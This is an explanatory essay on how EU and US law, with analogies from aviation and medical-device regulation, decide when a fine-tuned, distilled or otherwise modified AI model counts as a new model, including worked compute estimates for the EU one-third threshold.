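# When a Modified AI Model Counts as a New Model: Fine-Tuned, Distilled and Open-Weight Derivatives under Per-Model Approval

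## What does approving a model cover?

Per-model approval regulates artificial intelligence by attaching permission, or a set of legal duties, to a particular model rather than to the company that made it. Regulators already approve medicines this way, one drug at a time. The approach suits AI models less well because people routinely change them after release, often cheaply and often without asking whoever built them.

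Suppose a regulator tests a large language model, finds that it refuses to help with chemical weapons, and approves it for sale. A second firm then trains the model further on legal documents (a step called fine-tuning) and sells the result as an assistant for lawyers. The model the regulator tested is the original, and the second firm's product is a derivative, meaning any model made from another by further training, compression, merging or imitation. The regulator has tested only the original. The derivative may behave almost exactly like it, or may no longer refuse to help with chemical weapons.

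### Three legal answers

The law can treat the original approval as covering the derivative. The second firm then files nothing, and the original developer remains responsible for a model whose current behaviour it may never have observed. This is reasonable if the change is small or the regulator anticipated it when designing its tests, but it works poorly if fine-tuning removed the refusals that the regulator checked.

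Under a stricter rule, the approval lapses when the model is modified. The original stays lawful, but the modified copy has no approval, so the second firm must go back to the original or stop selling. This rule is easy to state but harsh in practice. It gives the seller no way to bring the modified copy to market, and it also applies to the original developer, who may update its own model many times a year and would lose its approval with each update.

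The derivative can instead need its own approval. The second firm then becomes an applicant, with its own tests and file, and takes responsibility for what it sells. Its file can build on the original developer's. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for documentation. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that recital 109 lets a fine-tuner document only the changes it made and rely on the original developer's documents for the rest.

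Real rules combine these answers, depending on how much the model was changed. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, for instance, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model when the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and takes on no duties as a model provider below that threshold. Any such rule needs a way to measure how much someone has changed a model, which depends on what a model is made of.

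### Weights and training compute

A language model is a large calculation that takes text, split into word fragments called tokens, and predicts the next token. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that calculation, often many billions of them. A training program sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with the real text and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model.

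Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

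The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

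If the second firm fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of legal text, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about one part in 150,000 of the original training compute. The number of parameters cancels out, so this share is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original ones. It measures how much training was added, but not what the model learned from it.

The estimate is rough. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, only those weights count. The formula also leaves out the computation used in reinforcement learning to generate the many sample answers the model learns from.

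### Ways to change a model

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* orders the common techniques from light to heavy customisation, starting with prompts and ending with distillation. The table adds quantisation and pruning, which shrink models, and merging, which combines them.

| Technique | What the modifier does | Effect on the weights | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writes instructions that accompany each request | None | Only the host |
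| Retrieval | Adds passages from a chosen store of documents to each request | None | Only the host |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on new examples | Changes some or all | The modifier, or a host that trains for it |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones likelier | Changes some or all | The modifier, or a host that trains for it |
| Adapters | Freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on | Leaves the old ones, adds new ones | The modifier, or a host that trains for it |
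| Quantisation | Stores each weight with less precision | Rounds them | The modifier |
| Pruning | Removes the weights that matter least | Deletes some | The modifier |
| Merging | Combines several models, for example by averaging | Blends them | The modifier, for every model in the merge |
| Distillation | Trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs | Leaves the teacher's alone; the student has its own | Nobody but the teacher's host, if outputs are available |

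Prompting and retrieval don't change the model the regulator reviewed, but the product can still be unsafe. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated documentation and puts workers in danger. The fault is in the documents, so approval of the model would not catch it, and rules on the finished product have to deal with it.

A modifier can change a model by adding a small set of trained weights called an adapter. In the best-known version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the modifier freezes a grid of original weights *W* and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so that the model runs on *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The modifier can hand over the adapter as a separate small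 file or merge it into the original weights, so that the two are no longer separate.

Quantisation and pruning are usually meant to reduce the memory and computation a model needs while keeping its behaviour the same. Storing a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 changes every weight and cuts the file from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. A rule that treated any change to the weights as a new model would therefore cover routine compression, but it would not cover giving the model a risky set of documents to retrieve from, because that leaves the weights unchanged.

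The last column of the table matters as much for regulation as the others. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the host trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result without receiving its weights. The host can screen the examples, refuse the job or shut the derivative down later. With open weights, the modifier does all the work privately. Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights, because the student model learns from answers that any paying customer could collect.

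People also combine these techniques. Someone might download an open-weight model, train an adapter, fold it into the model's weights, merge the result with another derivative, quantise it and upload it under a new name, all in a weekend. A per-model regime needs a rule for deciding which step, if any, created a new model.

### Duties and licences in late 2026

A pre-release licensing rule makes it unlawful to supply a model until an official approves it. As of late 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has such a rule for general-purpose models, but both have duties that attach to individual models.

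The AI Act is the fullest example. Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) must prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The provider does not have to wait for approval at any point. The Commission's strongest powers apply after the model is on the market, when it can order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

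The Act's check before sale, called conformity assessment, applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning finished applications in sensitive areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting job applicants' CVs as an example. A firm that builds such a tool can face this assessment whether or not it altered the model inside.

In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and under the text that CounselStack reproduces, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. But whether a person is a frontier developer depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use. On that wording,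 a small fine-tune of a frontier model could itself be a frontier model even though the firm that made it is not a frontier developer.

The only federal scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Members of Congress have proposed going further, and their bills treat modified models quite differently.

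The clearest licensing proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would also prohibit deployment until a model meets the bill's safety criteria. According to the text on congress.wiki, the ban applies to any person who deploys an "advanced artificial intelligence system" without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. The second firm in the opening case would therefore need to comply itself if its derivative counted as such a system.

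Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a checkpoint without a licence, since release does not depend on the outcome of any test. Unusually, the bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous levels of performance, so an original model can be covered because of what later modification could make it do. The bill does not specify how much modification the agency should consider, and with enough further training a great many models could qualify.

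The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require developers to publish a risk report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The bill defines substantial modification as a significant change in how the model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include adding a feature and releasing the weights, so a developer who published the weights of an unchanged model would have substantially modified it. The bill has no approval step, but according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

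In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. No text was public yet. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the November election.

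### Two ways to get the line wrong

If the rule is too broad, every small fine-tune needs approval. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations and that their number is likely to grow. A regulator that had to approve every modified model would spend most of its time on legal assistants and customer-service bots, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. Some modifiers could not assess their models properly, because they know too little about the underlying model to find its risks.

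If the rule is too narrow, it can leave no one responsible for a dangerous derivative. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that trains its model to refuse requests about acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier that overrides that training. The developer can point out that the regulator cleared its version, and the modifier had no obligation to the regulator if its change was small enough to fall outside the rule. The modifier need not intend harm, because a well-meant improvement in a model's abilities can also help an attacker. Ordinary liability law may still hold one of them responsible, but only after the harm has occurred.

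Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the unmodified model so that investigators can run the same tests on both versions. If the original behaves well and the derivative does not, they would attribute the fault to the modifier. This is sensible, but fault is harder to assign when a trivial amount of training was enough to remove the safeguards, because one could fairly blame the original developer for making them so weak.

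Williams and colleagues would first require the original developers to guard against risky modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach works best while the original developer hosts the model and can refuse fine-tuning jobs. It is much less effective once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies.

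## When does product law treat a changed product as new?

Regulators dealt with altered products long before AI. A factory might speed up a robot arm that passed its safety checks at a slower speed, or an airline might fit new wingtips to a jet. EU law treats many such changes as "substantial modifications" if they are large enough to bring new duties or require a new assessment. Whoever modifies the product in this way generally takes on the original manufacturer's duties.

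### The Blue Guide and the laws that followed it

The usual starting point is *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, the European Commission's non-binding handbook on product law. Under the handbook, "important changes or overhaul" can make an existing product legally new. A software change can be enough, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its summary, *New EU Blue Guide June 2022*.

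CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out the handbook's conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. Someone must also supply the changed product or put it into service. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the work.

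If a workshop replaces the worn motor in an electric saw with an identical one, that is a repair, and the saw remains the same product. If the workshop instead fits a much more powerful motor and sells the saw, the blade guard may no longer be adequate, and the workshop must assess and document the saw's safety as if it had built the saw itself. It can still reuse the old tests for anything the new motor doesn't affect. By the same logic, software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect the product's compliance.

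The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes a narrower version of this test binding from January 2027. A physical or digital change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either a guard or protective device that involves changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

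Whether speeding up the robot arm is a substantial modification depends on the protection the arm needs at the higher speed. It is substantial if the factory has to install a light curtain and connect it to the controls that stop the arm. If the existing fence still protects everyone, the modification isn't substantial, even though the arm now moves with more force.

Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer and must declare, on their sole responsibility, that it meets the rules. If the change affects the safety of only one machine on a production line, these duties cover only that machine. Non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they alter a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

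The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for people harmed by defective products, expressly including software. It takes its threshold for substantial modification from the relevant safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, it uses a test close to the Blue Guide's, under which a modification is substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and also creates a new, different or greater hazard.

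### The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI systems. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Recital 128*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

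| Test | Only unforeseen changes? | Must the hazard or risk change? | Is a new purpose enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Yes | Yes | Only if the hazard or risk also changes |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Yes, and the change must require specified extra protection | No |
| Product Liability Directive (fallback test) | Yes | Yes | Only if the hazard or risk also changes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | No, an effect on compliance is enough | Yes |

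The AI Act's test is the broadest of the four, but also the easiest to plan around, because the baseline is an initial assessment that the provider usually designs. CERRE notes that the provider can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that anticipates many kinds of change does more work at the start, but its customers need fewer reassessments later.

To illustrate the difficulty, CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If none of this was foreseen in the initial assessment, the changes are probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the department only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or lowers the score an applicant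 needs to reach the shortlist. It is also less clear if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which could happen without the retailer doing anything. Any of these three changes could affect who gets an interview.

Article 25 determines who is responsible after the change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes amendments from July 2026, makes another firm the provider of a high-risk system if that firm puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but must still help its successor by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing.

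The original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't say what form this restriction should take or whether technical safeguards must support it. If a sentence in the terms of service is enough, most providers will presumably include one, and the successor will have to assess a system it did not build using whatever information it can find.

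The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. For most sensitive uses, including recruitment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A modified recruitment tool may therefore count as new in law without any official having examined it. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

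The high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's update *EU AI Act News* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the compliance problems that led to the amendments partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Systems already in service on those dates generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so how the law treats modifications will also determine how long older systems stay outside the rules.

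### Why the rule does not reach general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Only high-risk systems undergo conformity assessment, so Article 3(23) provides no baseline to compare a modified general-purpose model with.

A general-purpose system can still become high-risk if its purpose changes. The firm from the opening example sells an assistant to lawyers. If it marketed the same assistant, with identical weights, to judges for researching and interpreting the law, it would face high-risk duties because the Act lists that use as high-risk. This rule works reasonably well when a firm builds and markets a product for a particular use, but it is harder to apply when employees start using a chatbot for something new.

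Hacker and Holweg argue that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its human resources department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the results. CERRE is less certain about a similar case where staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare skills. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. According to Mayer Brown, under the Commission's draft guidance a system already counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Much would then depend on how the provider worded its instructions and sales materials.

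The Act's articles contain no equivalent of Article 25 for changes to the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, also finds that the Act does not address who is responsible when someone modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model. Recital 109 limits a modifying provider's duties to the modification, but doesn't make clear whether modifying a model makes someone a provider.

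Hacker and Holweg fill the gap by analogy with Article 25, arguing that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should become its provider, as with high-risk systems. They say recital 109 shouldn't be read as covering only the original developer, who often won't know about the fine-tuning. The recital also refers to obligations along the value chain, which would be pointless if it concerned a single firm.

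Their best argument is an example in which an organisation takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech from the forum 4chan. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and a hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system, so nobody has to evaluate or reduce the added risk unless the organisation becomes a provider.

The analogy is still open to challenge because legislators limited Article 25 to high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg accept that this limit suggests legislators intended to place the model duties mainly on original developers. A recital can guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot create a duty that its articles lack. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Meanwhile, the Commission has adopted the one-third test in guidelines that draw on the Blue Guide.

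Hacker and Holweg also extend the rule on branding to models, with an odd result. A company that offered its employees a version of GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, but it could avoid this by calling the version "UnicornGPT". They defend the rule by arguing that a company lends its reputation to whatever carries its name. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but the rule doesn't depend on whether the model changed.

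### Liability for the modified version

Under Article 8(2) of the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer of that product. A person injured by a defect in the modified product can therefore sue the modifier without having to prove fault.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a new provider under the AI Act should also be a new manufacturer under the directive, if the directive's other conditions are met. The directive takes the meaning of "substantial" from product safety law, which for consumer goods would normally be the General Product Safety Regulation. They argue that the AI Act takes precedence because it is the more specific law on AI, so its definition would also apply to liability. They think it would be incoherent to use one test for AI in consumer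 products and another for AI elsewhere.

This works well for high-risk systems, where the AI Act provides a statutory definition. For general-purpose models, it depends on the analogy with Article 25. A court that rejected the analogy could conclude that safety law sets no threshold for modified models and apply the directive's fallback test, which looks at performance and risk. A firm that removed a model's refusals using little compute might then be a manufacturer for liability purposes while staying far below the one-third test. The two laws would no longer match, but the result would probably be better for an injured person.

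A lot also depends on the phrase "outside the manufacturer's control". Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer keeps control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can supply software updates itself or through someone else. A developer that fine-tunes its model on its own servers for a customer seems to fit this description. If a substantial modification within its control caused the defect, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the original release.

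Open-weight models are harder to classify because the directive does not settle whether a licence that lets anyone modify the model counts as consent to every modification, or whether consent must be more specific. The directive does exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists.

If the original developer and the modifier are both liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The developer and modifier can then settle their shares between themselves, but neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A court must also presume a defect, or the causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut this presumption, but it should still help people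 injured by AI products, since few could explain how a change in the weights produced a particular answer.

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models, which would make the cause of a harmful answer easier to trace. If a modified version gave a harmful answer and no reference copy of the original existed, the law would presume that the original developer was at fault until it showed otherwise. The proposal would need new legislation. It would also press developers to deposit copies of their most valuable asset, although they could instead rebut the presumption by showing evidence to a neutral third party.

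The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Claims over discrimination or defamation fall under other national rules. Those rules may require the claimant to prove fault, but they apply even to people whose changes to a product were too small to make them manufacturers.

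The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Injured people sue under national law, and they generally cannot enforce a directive against another private party until the state has implemented it. If a country is late, a claimant may have to rely on the older rules, which courts would interpret in line with the directive where they can.

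Product law may treat an older product as new when somebody changes it. DataGuidance notes that a substantial modification can result from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. Such a modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims under the directive expire.

### Approving only the change: aircraft

Aviation regulators have a more developed system for approving modifications. A type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, and each aircraft built to that design receives its own airworthiness certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and treats every other change as major.

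A firm that wants to make a major change to another company's design applies for a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original type certificate plus the FAA's approval of the change. For example, a company that designs new wingtips for an existing jet must show that the wingtips are safe and that the parts of the aircraft they affect still meet the rules. It has to examine wing loads and handling, but it does not have to certify the cabin doors again.

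After approval, the company must still report certain failures to the FAA and give written permission to anyone who uses its certificate to alter an aircraft. Maintenance records show which aircraft have the new wingtips, so if one wingtip cracks, the FAA can order inspections of the others.

An applicant cannot use this procedure, and needs a new type certificate, if the proposed change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again. A smaller change that is still significant must generally meet current safety standards instead of those that applied to the original design. One sign of a significant change is that the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Exceptions apply, for instance where meeting current standards would be impractical.

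A similar rule for AI would leave the original model's approval in place and add a separate approval for each derivative. The modifier would test what it changed and whatever the change affected. This resembles the documentation rule in recital 109, except that a regulator would review the result before release.

### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

US medical device law offers a useful approach to products that are updated often. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change needs a new clearance, and keeps a record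 if it decides that none is needed.

This is awkward for machine-learning software, which manufacturers may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Later changes that follow the plan need no new submission. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

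For example, the manufacturer of software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan would specify the source of the images, the test set, and how many collapsed lungs the new version must detect without raising too many false alarms. The manufacturer could release the retrained version to hospitals without a new submission only if it met these conditions. Training the software to detect lung cancer would require a new submission because that is outside the device's intended use.

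Congress also prevented a series of small changes from becoming a new baseline without further review. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device, it must use the version the FDA reviewed before any changes were made under the plan.

The plan covers only changes made by the manufacturer that submitted it. If another company significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, the FDA calls that company a remanufacturer and holds it to a manufacturer's duties. The FDA therefore has a named company to deal with in either case.

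The AI Act's exemption for changes that the provider determined in advance is based on a similar idea. CERRE recommends that the Commission's AI Office support the exemption with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that EU medical device regulators already publish. CERRE also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that these would add to the compliance burden.

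### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

These regimes compare the changed product with its written purpose. The X-ray software detects one condition, and an aircraft carries people within known limits of weight, speed and altitude. A general-purpose model has no comparable purpose, because its developer sells it for almost anything a customer wants to do with text. If customers start using the model to write contracts after years of using it to write code, nobody can say that its purpose has changed. According to CERRE, the EU framework does not fit general-purpose systems well because they lack an assessed baseline.

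The problem gets worse when software acts on its own. CERRE describes an AI agent with access to a company's internal systems that starts doing work the Act classifies as high-risk, although nobody deployed it for that. Article 25 depends on a person having changed the system's purpose, and in this case nobody may have done so.

A regulator could use its own test results as the baseline instead of a purpose. If it had tested whether the original model would help with chemical weapons, it could run the same test on the derivative and treat a worse result as an increase in risk. This would work reasonably well for the dangers the regulator had thought to test, but it would reveal little about most of the model's behaviour.

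Product law also assumes that the authorities can find whoever made the change. They can when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, because the developer has an account name and a record of the job, but often they cannot once the weights are public. Even for high-risk systems, CERRE finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. The Machinery Regulation's exemption for hobbyists makes sense because a home-modified lathe mostly endangers the people near it, whereas a home-modified model can be on thousands of computers a day after its maker uploads it.

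The assumption that fails most seriously for AI models is that a change has limited effects. Engineers can usually identify which parts of an aircraft new wingtips affect, and the rule that spares them from certifying the other parts depends on this. Fine-tuning may adjust every weight in a model, and Hacker and Holweg note that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. A modifier that trained a model on legal documents has no obvious way to know which of the old safety tests it can skip.

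The same difficulty arises in liability law. Under the Product Liability Directive, a modifier avoids liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. The maker of the more powerful saw could point to a faulty handle, but a firm that fine-tuned all of a model's weights has no untouched part to point to. Using an adapter would not help much, because every answer still depends on the old and new weights together. The firm would do better to show that the original model gives the same harmful answer, though this argument concerns the model's behaviour rather than its parts.

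The effects of a change can be hard to bound in conventional products too. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified in 2017 under an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Certification failed to identify the full effects of the change, even though aviation has decades of engineering data, detailed records and a regulator that reviews designs before flight.

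CERRE gives an example from a hospital, where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide how closely to monitor patients afterwards. The provider of the first system retrains it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives a different pattern of scores from the one it was designed for, and it may miss patients who are deteriorating. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. A general-purpose model might be built into thousands of products, so an update to it could cause the same problem in many of them at once.

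The predetermined change plan is probably the easiest of these tools to reuse. A developer that hosts its own model could agree with a regulator on a set of tests and minimum results, release any update that passed, and seek a new review for any that didn't. The plan would cover only the dangers the tests checked for, but the developer would know what it had changed and could switch back to the previous version if something went wrong. The plan would not apply to someone who fine-tuned a downloaded copy.

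## How does the EU's one-third compute test work?

A general-purpose model has no written purpose against which to compare a modified version, so EU regulators look mainly at how much training the modification took. A firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties on model providers began to apply.

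### From recital 97 to a number

The rule's legal basis is thin. Recital 97 of the AI Act notes that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article sets out when this happens. The Commission borrowed from the Blue Guide, under which only important changes make a product new. It concluded that someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

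This is the governing test, and it concerns the effects of a change. The Commission calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" for applying the test. It accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but wanted a measure that small firms could estimate fairly easily. In an earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) had considered benchmarks too immature to provide reliable criteria.

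It is unclear how firm the one-third threshold is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it almost as the test itself: modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original's compute. Under the guidelines, however, the figure is only an indication, and officials must assess each case. A firm might train a model with systemic risk to stop refusing requests in a few hours, using a negligible share of the original's compute. The firm would not be a provider on the FAQ's wording, but it could be one under the governing test, because the systemic risk may have changed a great deal.

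In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, compliance practitioners Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) treat a modification's effect on the model as the overriding rule and describe two approaches firms can take. A cautious firm treats every adaptation as a possible trigger and documents it. A more pragmatic firm assumes that it has duties only if the change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold, and prepares to defend that view. The cautious approach takes little work for a firm that modifies an ordinary model, because the paperwork covers only the change. It takes much more for a firm that modifies a model with systemic risk, because the provider of such a model must also evaluate it and report incidents.

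A firm can also exceed the one-third threshold without becoming a provider of a general-purpose model. If it used 40% of a language model's original training compute to turn the model into one that only transcribes speech, the result would no longer be general-purpose. The Commission gives a transcription model as an example of a model that the rules don't cover even though its training compute is high enough to qualify.

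The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on model providers and has said it will base enforcement on the interpretation in them. A firm that ignored the guidelines would be relying on a court to reject that interpretation.

### What counts as training compute?

A modifier can estimate its compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the formula given earlier. It can also work from its hardware:

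training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

In its example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second but achieves half of that in practice. On those assumptions, 1,000 chips running for 30 days perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

The meaning of "training compute" depends on the model's class. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission uses cumulative compute, which also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

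This can change the result considerably for reinforcement learning and similar methods. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a model generates 100 equally long samples and is then trained on the best 10, generation takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. The cumulative figure is therefore more than four times the figure for training alone. A modification that came to 10% of the original's compute for training alone could come to about 43% on the cumulative count, if the original developer had used little synthetic data.

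The guidelines don't state which definition a modifier should use to count its own compute. Presumably it should use the one for the original model's class, so that it measures both parts of the ratio the same way. Even then, one could argue that samples generated during reinforcement learning contribute directly to the updates and belong in the narrow count too.

Some computation does not count even towards the cumulative total. Developers can leave out safety testing, evaluations, failed experiments, the training of teacher models used in distillation, and the training of separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

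### The numbers for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold.

Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for a specialist product, uses about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.006% of the original compute. To cross the one-third threshold, a firm would need about 5.2 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. On the Commission's assumptions, that would occupy about 10,000 H100 chips for a month. Very few companies could do this, and those that could might well prefer to train their own model.

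Companies that do extensive further training on open-weight models are the most likely to cross the one-third threshold. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Composer 2 exceeds the threshold if Cursor's training used more than a third as much compute as went into Kimi K2.5, or more than a quarter of the finished model's total. Products of this kind use far more reinforcement learning than an ordinary fine-tune, so whether they cross the threshold could depend on the choice between the narrow and cumulative counts.

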